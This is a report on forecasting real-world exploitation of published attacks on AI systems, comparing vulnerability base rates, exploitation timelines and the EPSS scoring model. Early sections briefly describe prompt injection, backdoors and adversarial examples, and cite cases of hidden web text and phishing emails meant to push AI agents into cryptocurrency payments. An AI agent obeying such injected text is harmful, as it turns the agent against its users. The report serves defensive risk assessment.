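# Forecasting when laboratory attacks on AI systems are used by real attackers

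## What counts as exploitation, and when the clock starts

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems that exploit how those systems learn from data. Researchers have altered images so that a classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and have hidden text in web pages that language models obeyed as if their users had typed it. They have published hundreds of these attacks. Real attackers have used some of them, a few within days, but many remain unused.

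Nobody can defend an AI system against every published attack at once, so defenders have to guess which ones attackers will use next. A forecast estimates how likely it is that somebody will use a given published attack for real within a given time. This definition leaves open what "for real" means and which day to count from.

### Terms from software security

Specialists in software security have asked the same question about ordinary bugs for decades, and most of the terms come from them.

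A proof of concept is a demonstration, usually by researchers, that an attack can work. For a software flaw, it is typically code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that public code can raise the chance of an attack but does not show that anyone has attacked or will. The agency adds that attackers also exploit flaws for which no public code exists. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws catalogued in 2025, and linked much of the year's growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of them nonfunctional or misleading.

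Exploitation in the wild means using an attack against systems whose owners did not agree to be tested. CISA asks for reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It does not count scanning for vulnerable machines or security research, but it does count failed attempts, such as an attack on a machine that turns out not to be vulnerable. It also counts break-ins to honeypots, which are decoys set up to record what attackers do, but it classifies even successful ones as "attempted" because the attacker gets nothing real.

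A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs and CISA sponsors. A KEV, or known exploited vulnerability, is a flaw with evidence of real use. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list only if the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. VulnCheck keeps a longer list. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's own decoys had recorded attacks on 61 of them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A forecaster who predicts that a flaw "will be exploited by June" therefore has to say which list will determine whether the prediction was correct.

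A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before it is publicly disclosed or before a fix exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts flaws exploited before a patch was public. That works well for browsers, but for AI systems the date of disclosure is a more useful marker. *Securing AI*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only partly. If a flaw is never fully patched, every attack on it counts as a zero-day, and the term no longer separates early attacks from later ones.

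### Four kinds of attack on AI systems

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that grew out of work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks into eleven types. Most of the evidence about whether real attackers use these methods concerns four kinds of attack. The definitions below largely follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute.

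An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes make a wrong answer more likely. An attacker without that access can query the model repeatedly or try a transfer attack, which means building the example on a substitute model and hoping it also works on the target.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision system misread a physical scene. It has to keep working as the angle and viewpoint change, so its designers optimise it over many simulated views. This is hard, and *FRAME* (2025), a framework for rating the risk of attacks on machine learning, found that digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every domain it covered.

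Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because an application combines its own trusted instructions with untrusted text in a single input. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in, and indirect when it is in a page, email or file that the model reads. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that run commands or make payments as well as produce text.

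A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small square of white pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker either tampers with the training data or gives away a finished model that already contains the backdoor.

Attackers can also target an AI product without using any of these. Garrity identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, in tools for building models, routing requests to them and running agents. Attackers broke into LangFlow, a tool for assembling AI workflows, then harvested credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. None of the reported steps depended on fooling a model. The long record of ordinary software flaws is a fair guide to how soon this kind of break-in happens, but the record for attacks on a model's behaviour is much thinner.

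### Five stages between a paper and a crime

An attack can be "real" to five different degrees:

1. Researchers make it work on a research model, under conditions they control.
2. Researchers make it work on a deployed product.
3. Outsiders attempt it against systems whose owners have not agreed to a test.
4. An attempt succeeds against a victim.
5. Attackers use it repeatedly for gain.

MITRE uses a similar but shorter scale in ATLAS, its public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of maturity for each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) describes how users can now filter techniques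 by maturity on the ATLAS website. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has a comparable field. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* lists its values as unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked, where "attacked" applies if anyone has attempted an attack, successfully or not, or if a toolkit exists that would make attacks easier. Both scales stop making distinctions at about the point where victims start losing money, so the list above continues to stages four and five.

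Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in academic papers. The papers often supposed that outsiders could alter more of the training data, or send a model more queries, than companies generally allow, although all six attacks in the survey remained possible in some settings. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that researchers can publish an attack because it exposes a weakness, while companies have little reason to describe the defences they already run. For both reasons, someone who reads only the papers will overrate the attacks.

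Researchers can break real products quickly when they try. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. But criminals do not necessarily go on to attack the products that researchers break. Vassilev and colleagues list several commercial security products that researchers had fooled, including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, and say that these demonstrations had not led to attacks in the wild.

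News reports now describe attempts by outsiders. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covered emails, caught by another company, Barracuda, that were written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. Planting such text is an attempt, which is stage three, and doesn't show whether any agent paid.

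Attacks on face recognition have moved from the laboratory to real use. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 ID.me, an identity-checking company that several US states used to screen benefit claims, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. They also describe a later case in which, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs and got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

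A forecast has to say in advance whether a cruder relative of the published attack counts as exploitation. NIST's taxonomy correctly classes the wigs as evasion of a machine-learning system, though using them required no computation. The same taxonomy reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the study identified 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. Criminals do alter images to get past AI classifiers, but on this evidence they do not use the published algorithms to do it.

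Many disputes between forecasters come down to stages. For any given attack and deadline, the later stages cannot be more likely than the earlier ones, because repeated theft requires a first success and a success requires an attempt:

P(repeated use for gain) ≤ P(success against a victim) ≤ P(attempt by outsiders)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of an attempt within a year, a one-in-three chance that an attempt leads to a victim that year, and a 50% chance that a first victim is followed by repeated use before the year ends. The probability of exploitation within the year is then 60% if any attempt counts, 20% if there must be a victim, and 10% if there must be repeated use. Two forecasters could therefore give 60% and 10% while disagreeing only about what "exploited" means.

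### Three places to start the clock

The measured delay before real use depends just as heavily on when the clock starts. It can start when researchers first publish a technique, when a particular product becomes vulnerable to it, or when someone discloses a flaw in that product.

The delay before exploitation depends on whether it is counted from the technique, the product or the flaw. In a hypothetical case, researchers publish a way of hiding instructions in emails in January 2023, when few assistants can do more with an email than summarise it. In January 2026 a company releases an assistant that can also forward messages and open attachments. In June a researcher discloses a specific way to make that assistant leak a user's files, and in July a thief uses it. The delay is 42 months from the technique, six months from the product and one month from the flaw. All three figures are correct,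 but the first mostly measures how long it took for a product worth attacking to appear, while the last measures how fast a thief can use a published method.

Most of the available statistics use the last of these clocks, because CVE entries have dates, but they stop it at different events. Garrity measures from the publication of the CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures from publication to the day CISA acted on the evidence by adding the flaw to its KEV list. The interval can be negative if attackers exploit the flaw before it is disclosed.

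AI attacks don't fit this system well, because a technique has no CVE number and so no official start date. The chipmaker NVIDIA has argued that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks but not models, saying that susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a statistical property of a model and doesn't meet the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Prompt injection has an entry in CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, but CWE catalogues types of weakness, not the individual product flaws that CVE lists. Minutes of the CVE Board record a draft playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. Its drafters thought that most of the trouble arises in the applications built on models.

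A prompt injection flaw in one named product may therefore get a CVE number and a date, but the technique behind it does not. CISA lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so an attack on a model's behaviour can be in daily use without ever being listed. Its absence is not evidence that attackers have ignored it.

### AI as target and AI as tool

News reports use "AI attack" both for attacks on AI systems and for attacks that use AI as a tool. Someone attacks an AI system by fooling it, hijacking it or stealing from it. A criminal uses AI as a tool by having a language model write phishing emails or search a program for flaws. Garrity's count of 28 exploited flaws in AI products concerns AI as a target. Garrity separately counts 1,061 flaws that people found with AI assistance, 14 of which attackers had exploited. That count concerns AI as a tool, and most of the affected software need not have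 anything to do with AI. Jailbreaks are a borderline case, because the user attacks a model in order to use it as a tool.

The forecast is about attacks on AI systems, but AI also matters as a tool because it changes how much effort and time an attack takes to prepare. If a model can turn the written disclosure of a flaw in an agent into working code, or test thousands of wordings of a prompt injection overnight, attacks that once took too much work become worth trying. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reported that Google's threat analysts expect AI to speed up both attack and defence. Delays recorded before such tools existed come from attackers who worked by hand, so anyone using them today has to correct them. The direction of that correction is debatable, since defenders can use the same tools to find a flaw and fix it first.

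## How often disclosed software flaws are exploited, and how soon

As far as anyone can tell, attackers do not exploit most published software flaws. For the first half of 2026, Garrity put the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones at 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The median time to exploit for the 495 newly exploited flaws was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. For 23.43% of the 495, the evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier.

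A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a comparable group of past cases. A forecast starts from the base rate and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the current case. Many base rates are available for ordinary software, but they seem to contradict one another. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 5.0 days, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a mean of minus seven days. The figures can all be right, because the companies measured different things.

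### The spread behind the median

Garrity's counts show a cluster of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, and a long tail first exploited years later.

| Delay from publication to first evidence | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
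| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The median fell from 120 to 80 days mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were old. The share of flaws for which evidence took more than a year to arrive fell from 36% in 2025 to 30% in early 2026, while the share that took between a month and a year grew. The share with evidence within 31 days hardly changed, going from 38% to 39%. These counts don't support Garrity's broader conclusion that exploitation is getting much faster overall.

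A forecaster is better off using the whole table than the median, because few of these flaws have a delay close to 80 days. If attackers ever exploit a flaw, there is a fair chance that they do so by the day it is made public, and a slightly higher chance that they take more than a year.

### Why other reports give much shorter delays

Rapid7's median delay is as short as 5.0 days mostly because of the flaws it sampled. The company looked only at flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 out of 10 that were published in 2025 and later added to CISA's list. The report came out in March 2026, so no flaw in that group could have a delay of much more than a year. Garrity's 2025 figures include 320 flaws that attackers first exploited more than a year after publication. Removing those leaves 564 flaws and lowers the median delay from 120 days to somewhere in the first month.

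Rapid7 also measures to a later endpoint than VulnCheck does, the day CISA listed the flaw. VulnCheck's evidence of exploitation usually predates CISA's listing, sometimes by years (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). Using the listing date should therefore lengthen Rapid7's delays, but they are still shorter than VulnCheck's, which shows how strongly the choice of flaws affects the results. CISA added 245 flaws to its list in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884 to its own.

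Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, instead measures from the release of a patch. Its mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. It estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. An earlier Mandiant study covered 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, 97 of them zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The average that year was five days, down from 32 in 2021 and 2022.

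A single very early case can also pull the mean below zero. If attackers first exploit nine of ten flaws ten days after the patch, and a spy agency first exploits the tenth 180 days before the patch, the mean is minus nine days but the median is plus ten. Kutscher (2026) announced the 2025 estimate in *M-Trends 2026* and wrote that exploitation was "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The 97 zero-days out of 138 flaws establish this for the flaws that Mandiant studies, but the mean alone does not.

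| Source | Flaws in the sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrity | Any age, first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Severe, published in 2025, later on CISA's list | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median 5.0 days, mean 28.5 days |
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Patch release | First exploitation | Mean of about −7 days for 2025 |

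### What earlier studies found about the clock

Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, measured how long a CVE number exists before the public sees the entry. The median was 51 days and the mean 162, and a quarter of the entries took more than about 160 days. Somebody has therefore usually known about a flaw for weeks before any measurement that starts at publication begins.

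The same paper gives two versions of a 2020 finding by Chen, of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One is that 80% of exploits were written before the CVE was published, by 23 days on average. The other is that 80% of CVEs have a public exploit by the time they are published. The second is hard to believe, since Leverett and colleagues also report earlier work by Allodi showing that most flaws have no exploit at all. The first fits their own experience that a researcher often has to write a basic exploit to convince a company that a flaw deserves a CVE. Such an exploit is a proof of concept, so the 23 days measure how far demonstrations precede publication and are little evidence about attacks.

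In an older analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group, patches came out about nine days after disclosure on average, although 59% came out the same day. The group's analysts also warned that the date of first exploitation often stays private, and that attacks may have begun before anyone noticed. In 2025, for example, attackers exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, traced the exploitation back to at least 9 August, with suspicious activity from 10 July. They began tracking the campaign only in late September, when executives were receiving extortion emails, so a database consulted in early September would have shown no exploitation.

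### From exploited flaws to any new flaw

The delays given so far cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so the median of 5.0 days does not apply to severe flaws in general. Rapid7 counted just over 18,100 severe flaws published in 2025 and confirmed exploitation of 146 of them, or 0.8%. If about half of those 146 reached CISA's list within five days, the chance that a severe flaw picked at random did so was around 0.4%, or one in 250.

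Garrity's figures allow a similar calculation for flaws of every severity. If 495 exploited flaws equal 1.4% of the flaws published in the same half-year, there were about 35,000 published flaws:

495 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 35,000

Roughly 200 of the flaws published in that half-year had evidence of exploitation within 31 days:

200 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.6%

That rate, about one in 175, is the most useful of these numbers for a forecaster who knows only that a flaw has just been published.

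The 1.4% is a ratio between two different groups of flaws, not the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. The 495 flaws in the numerator were first exploited in the first half of 2026, and at least 148 of them were more than a year old. The 35,000 in the denominator were published in that half-year, and attackers may first exploit some of them in 2028. The ratio can therefore fall even if the probability of exploitation stays the same. For example, if attackers eventually exploit exactly 2% of flaws, half of them in the half-year of publication and half in the next, a steady 20,000 new flaws per half-year gives a ratio of 400 to 20,000, or 2%. If publications then jump to 30,000, attackers exploit 300 of the new flaws and 200 of the previous batch, so the ratio drops to 1.7% while the probability is still 2%.

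Changes in record-keeping also affect the figures. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to three organisations, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning CVE numbers on a large scale to flaws in WordPress plugins. Leverett and colleagues found abrupt jumps in the yearly number of published flaws around 2005 and 2017.

An average over 35,000 flaws is also a poor guide to how likely an unusual one is to be exploited. Content management systems, which run many websites, made up a third of the exploited flaws in early 2026. Proof-of-concept code also makes a large difference. In Mandiant's data for 2023, 28% of the flaws with a public exploit were known to have been exploited. That is far above 1.4%, but most demonstrations still led to no known attack. The release of an exploit also did not reliably predict when attacks would begin. Attackers quickly exploited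 a simple flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a WordPress plugin, once an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network devices that had public exploits and immediate attention, because getting past the devices' protections took skill and persistence.

### Flaws that have not had time to be exploited

One way to avoid the mismatch in the 1.4% is to follow a cohort, meaning all the flaws published in one period, and count how many of them attackers exploit. Rapid7's 0.8% comes from a cohort, but a flaw published in January 2025 had eleven months to be exploited before the year ended, while one published in late December had a few days. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that outcomes are missing because observation stopped before the event could occur or be seen. A flaw that attackers will exploit next spring can't yet be distinguished from one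 they will never exploit.

Recent cohorts therefore always look safer than they will turn out to be, and their delays look shorter, because only the flaws that attackers exploited quickly have been counted so far. Garrity shades the unfinished parts of the cohort chart for this reason. Censoring also weakens the finding in Mandiant's study of 2023 that attackers exploited nearly all of the patched flaws in the sample within six months of the patch. A study of flaws disclosed in one recent year cannot include those that attackers first exploit three years later, and VulnCheck's data contains many of those.

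The standard correction is to estimate the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Each flaw counts only for as long as someone has watched it. Take an invented case in which 10,000 flaws appear in January and another 10,000 in April, and counting stops at the end of June. In each batch, attackers exploit 60 flaws during the first three months. In the next three months, which only the January batch has lived through, they exploit another 20. Dividing all 140 exploited flaws by all 20,000 gives 0.7%. The correct calculation takes the periods separately:

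- Months one to three: 120 of 20,000, or 0.6%.
- Months four to six: 20 of the 9,940 January flaws not yet exploited, or 0.2%.
- Chance of exploitation within six months: 1 − (0.994 × 0.998) ≈ 0.8%.

The gap between 0.7% and 0.8% is small here because half the flaws had a full six months of observation. The gap can be large when most of a cohort is a few weeks old, as happens whenever publications surge.

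A simpler precaution is to compare cohorts only over a window that all of them have completed. Garrity's figure for exploitation within 31 days nearly meets this condition. If counting stopped at the end of June 2026, flaws published that month had not yet had their full 31 days, so the total of roughly 200 will rise a little.

### Has the window collapsed?

Rapid7 (2026), announcing the report, said that the "predictive lead time" defenders once had between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had "largely disappeared". Its evidence is that the median delay for severe flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. Over the same period, the number of severe flaws exploited in the year they were published rose from 71 to 146. The number of flaws that scored highly on EPSS, a public system for predicting exploitation, but had not yet been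 exploited fell from 338 to 65.

Garrity's data for the same period are much steadier. Time to exploit in 2025 was "highly consistent" with 2024. The share of flaws exploited on or before publication went from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025 and back to 23.4% in early 2026. Within 31 days of publication, attackers exploited 196 flaws in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. The first two must also be half-year figures, since the table above has 336 such cases for the whole of 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, which implies about 24,000 in the previous half-year. If attackers exploited about 195 of those within 31 days, the chance that they exploit a random new flaw within a month has fallen from about 0.8% to about 0.6%.

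The number of zero-days exploited each year has not surged either. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, all within the range of 60 to 100 that has held for about five years.

Some of Rapid7's evidence is weaker than it looks. The average EPSS score fell sharply in 2025, so fewer flaws would have scored above Rapid7's cut-off even if attackers had behaved exactly as before. Censoring may explain part of the fall in the mean delay. If Rapid7 used up-to-date listings for both years, the 2024 flaws had an extra year for late exploitation to be recorded, which would raise their average. Better reporting probably explains part of the rise in exploited severe flaws, from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Attackers are unlikely to have become twenty times as active in three years while the number of zero-days stayed level.

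But the claim has some support. Mandiant's mean fell by about 70 days between 2018 and 2025. Sampling is unlikely to explain a drop that large, although better detection of zero-days may have contributed. Charrier and colleagues also saw Chinese espionage groups sharing exploits more efficiently, so that several groups now attack a flaw soon after its disclosure. For example, at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and Mandiant tracked six more that exploited it afterwards.

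Most likely, attackers have become faster at exploiting the few flaws they badly want, but the number of such flaws has not grown as fast as disclosures. Defenders should assume they will get no warning before one of these flaws is exploited. For other flaws, disclosure is weaker evidence of a coming attack than it was two years ago. Garrity cautions that it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the surge in disclosures. Many flaws are first exploited a year or more after disclosure, so the answer for early 2026 will not be clear until at least 2027.

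### Slow patching and the long tail

Attackers can still exploit old flaws because many machines stay unpatched. The telecoms company Verizon tracks patching in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), using data from security firms. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the contribution of one of these firms, Qualys, which followed more than a billion records of known exploited flaws on individual systems. The result is a survival curve, which here shows the share of cases still unpatched over time. It therefore measures how fast defenders patch, not how fast attackers strike. In the 2025 data, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. About 9% of cases, roughly 47 million, looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

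Verizon's report also found, according to CyberScoop, that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Qualys reports a steady median of nine days from detection to closure. The two medians are compatible if Qualys counts each machine separately, since an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has fixed every affected machine. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

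Abbasi blames the workload rather than the defenders. The number of cases grew from 68.7 million in the first of four yearly reports to 527.3 million in the last. Organisations had patched 63.7 million of the latest cases before CISA listed the flaw. That was 30% more than a year earlier, but a smaller share of the total.

Verizon also reports the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw, which Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives as 31%, more than for any other way in. Mandiant found 32% among the investigations where it could identify the entry point. Rapid7 found 24.6% among its incidents, fewer than began with accounts that lacked proper multi-factor authentication. So although attackers exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred, those flaws account for about a quarter to a third of the break-ins these companies see.

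### Flaws in AI software

Of the 495 exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list, 28 (5.7%) are in AI products. Most of these products have little to do with the chatbots the public uses. They include LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models; MLflow, which tracks model-building experiments; Anyscale's Ray, which spreads AI workloads over many machines; and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own hardware. The list also includes tools for automating work with AI, such as n8n, Dify, Flowise and Langflow. Many of these products are open source. Garrity describes them as often easy targets for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the machine. They may also hold passwords and sensitive company data. An attacker who gets in has much the same opportunities as on any other poorly protected server.

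VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28. The attackers who broke into Langflow used two of its flaws. Garrity thinks the credentials they harvested were probably for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude, where a stolen key lets a thief use models at the victim's expense.

Both Langflow flaws have CVE numbers from 2026, which is normally the year of assignment, and attackers exploited them before the end of June. The delay from publication was therefore at most about six months, and may have been much shorter. That is unremarkable for ordinary software, where roughly 70% of newly exploited flaws take less than a year. Garrity does not place AI among the fastest categories, which were security tools, developer tools, device-management platforms and desktop applications.

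The delay between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation will look short for AI software for some time, whatever attackers do, because many of the products are new. A tool released in 2024 cannot yet have a flaw that attackers first exploited four years after publication, but 11% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's latest count had been public that long. Forecasters comparing AI tools with old business software should count only exploitation within the same period after publication for both, such as the first year.

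The 28 flaws also don't give a rate without a count of all the flaws published in AI products. At the general ratio of 1.4%, they would imply 2,000 published flaws in the half-year. If fewer were published, attackers exploited flaws in AI products more often than flaws in general.

CISA had not listed either Langflow flaw when Garrity wrote, so Rapid7's method would have missed both. Both would also have counted as unexploited in a forecast settled by CISA's list.

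## Predicting which flaws will be exploited

A base rate gives every new flaw the same probability of being exploited, but a defender usually knows details that distinguish one flaw from another, such as who makes the software and whether anyone has published code that attacks it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses such details to estimate, for each published CVE, the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes new scores daily for free. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), 111 security products used the scores by January 2025.

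### How EPSS works

The original version is the easiest to follow because it was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) used data on 25,159 flaws published over two years. Attackers had exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within twelve months of publication. The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It has 16 variables, of which seven identify the software's vendor, two record whether exploit code exists, six describe the flaw, and one counts the references in its CVE entry.

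Every flaw starts at −6.18, and each variable adds or subtracts points. The paper's example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop. It gains 2.44 for the vendor, 1.50 for public proof-of-concept code, 2.00 because someone had built an exploit into a ready-made attack tool, 2.42 for its ten references, 0.57 for letting an attacker run code and 0.23 for working remotely. A formula then converts the total into a probability of exploitation within twelve months:

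−6.18 + 2.44 + 1.50 + 2.00 + 2.42 + 0.57 + 0.23 = 2.98

P = 1 / (1 + e^−2.98) ≈ 95%

Without the two items for exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. People tend to write exploits for flaws that attackers would want anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that publishing the code raised the risk from 37% to 95%. Some of the points also reflect record-keeping. A flaw in a Google product loses 0.89, which the paper attributes to Google registering many flaws, few of which anyone exploits.

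Version 2 came out in February 2022 and shortened the forecast to 30 days, because most defenders plan their patching about a month ahead. It also replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors of earlier ones. This method can detect combinations of factors, such as a type of flaw that attackers favour only in one vendor's products.

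*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which has 1,477 inputs. They include the vendor, the flaw's age and type, phrases in its description, mentions on Twitter, and exploit code on sites such as GitHub. The outcome data came from decoys and intrusion detectors run by four organisations, which recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws between July 2016 and December 2022. The model learns which inputs tend to precede attempts, then applies those patterns to new inputs each day. Exploit code was the most influential group of inputs.

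An attempt counts even if it fails, and even if the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore forecasts attempts by outsiders, the third of the five stages described earlier. It also counts old flaws again each month that someone attacks them. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports activity against about 12,000 flaws a month, far more than VulnCheck's count of newly exploited ones.

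### Coverage and efficiency

A team that can't patch every flaw wants to know how many of the dangerous ones it will patch and how much of its work it will waste. Coverage, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the team patched. Efficiency, which they call precision, is the share of patched flaws that attackers exploited.

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will try to exploit 50 of them next month. The company patches 100 flaws, including 30 of those 50. Its coverage is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and its efficiency is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. Patching all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 5%.

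Jacobs and colleagues compared several patching rules against the attempts recorded in December 2022. For CVSS severity scores and both versions of EPSS, the table uses the cut-off that best balanced coverage and efficiency.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Efficiency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS of 9.7 or higher | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On CISA's KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
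| EPSS version 2, 16% or higher | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3, 36% or higher | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The reported 82% improvement is in the area under a curve that plots efficiency against coverage across every possible cut-off. A perfect model would score 1. Version 2 scored 0.429 and version 3 scored 0.779. The 82% is the increase between those two scores, not the share of predictions that were right.

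The scores are meant to be true probabilities, so attackers should go on to exploit about 10% of the flaws that score 10%. Version 3 came close to this in the December test. As further evidence, the paper cites a Brier score of 0.0162. This is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect. A low Brier score is easier to achieve when exploitation is rare. Attackers targeted nearly 8,000 of about 192,000 flaws that month, so giving every flaw the same 4% would have scored about 0.04, which is still more than twice the error of EPSS.

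The current version, the fifth, was released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an area of 0.633 for it, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026 and about 0.025 for random guessing. Version 3's higher score of 0.779 does not necessarily mean it was better, because since version 4 the outcome data has also included malware activity and detections on individual computers. The 23% gain over version 4 is a fairer comparison, although the figure comes from the developer, which also sells hourly updates of the scores, according to its *EPSS Models*.

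### Criticisms and replies

Outsiders can't easily check such figures, so users have to rely on the developers' own tests. CERT/CC (2022), a coordination centre for software flaws, complained in a critique of version 2 that even most members of the EPSS working group had no access to the code or data. FIRST says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that several commercial partners supplied their data on condition that it stay private.

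CERT/CC also objected to the phrase "exploited in the wild". In version 2 of EPSS, this meant roughly that one of two security companies had detected an attempt on a customer's network. Only about 10% of CVE entries had a detection rule, so most flaws could never be counted as exploited. CERT/CC guessed that the customers were mostly ordinary offices in North America, and noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to be exploiting. Later versions draw on more sources, which should reduce the problem, but a hospital or factory still has reason to check whether the scores fit the attacks it sees.

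The harshest test so far is *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft flaws and sorted the scores into bands. No two systems agreed much more than they would by chance, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Of 1,226 flaws on CISA's list, only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS score of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

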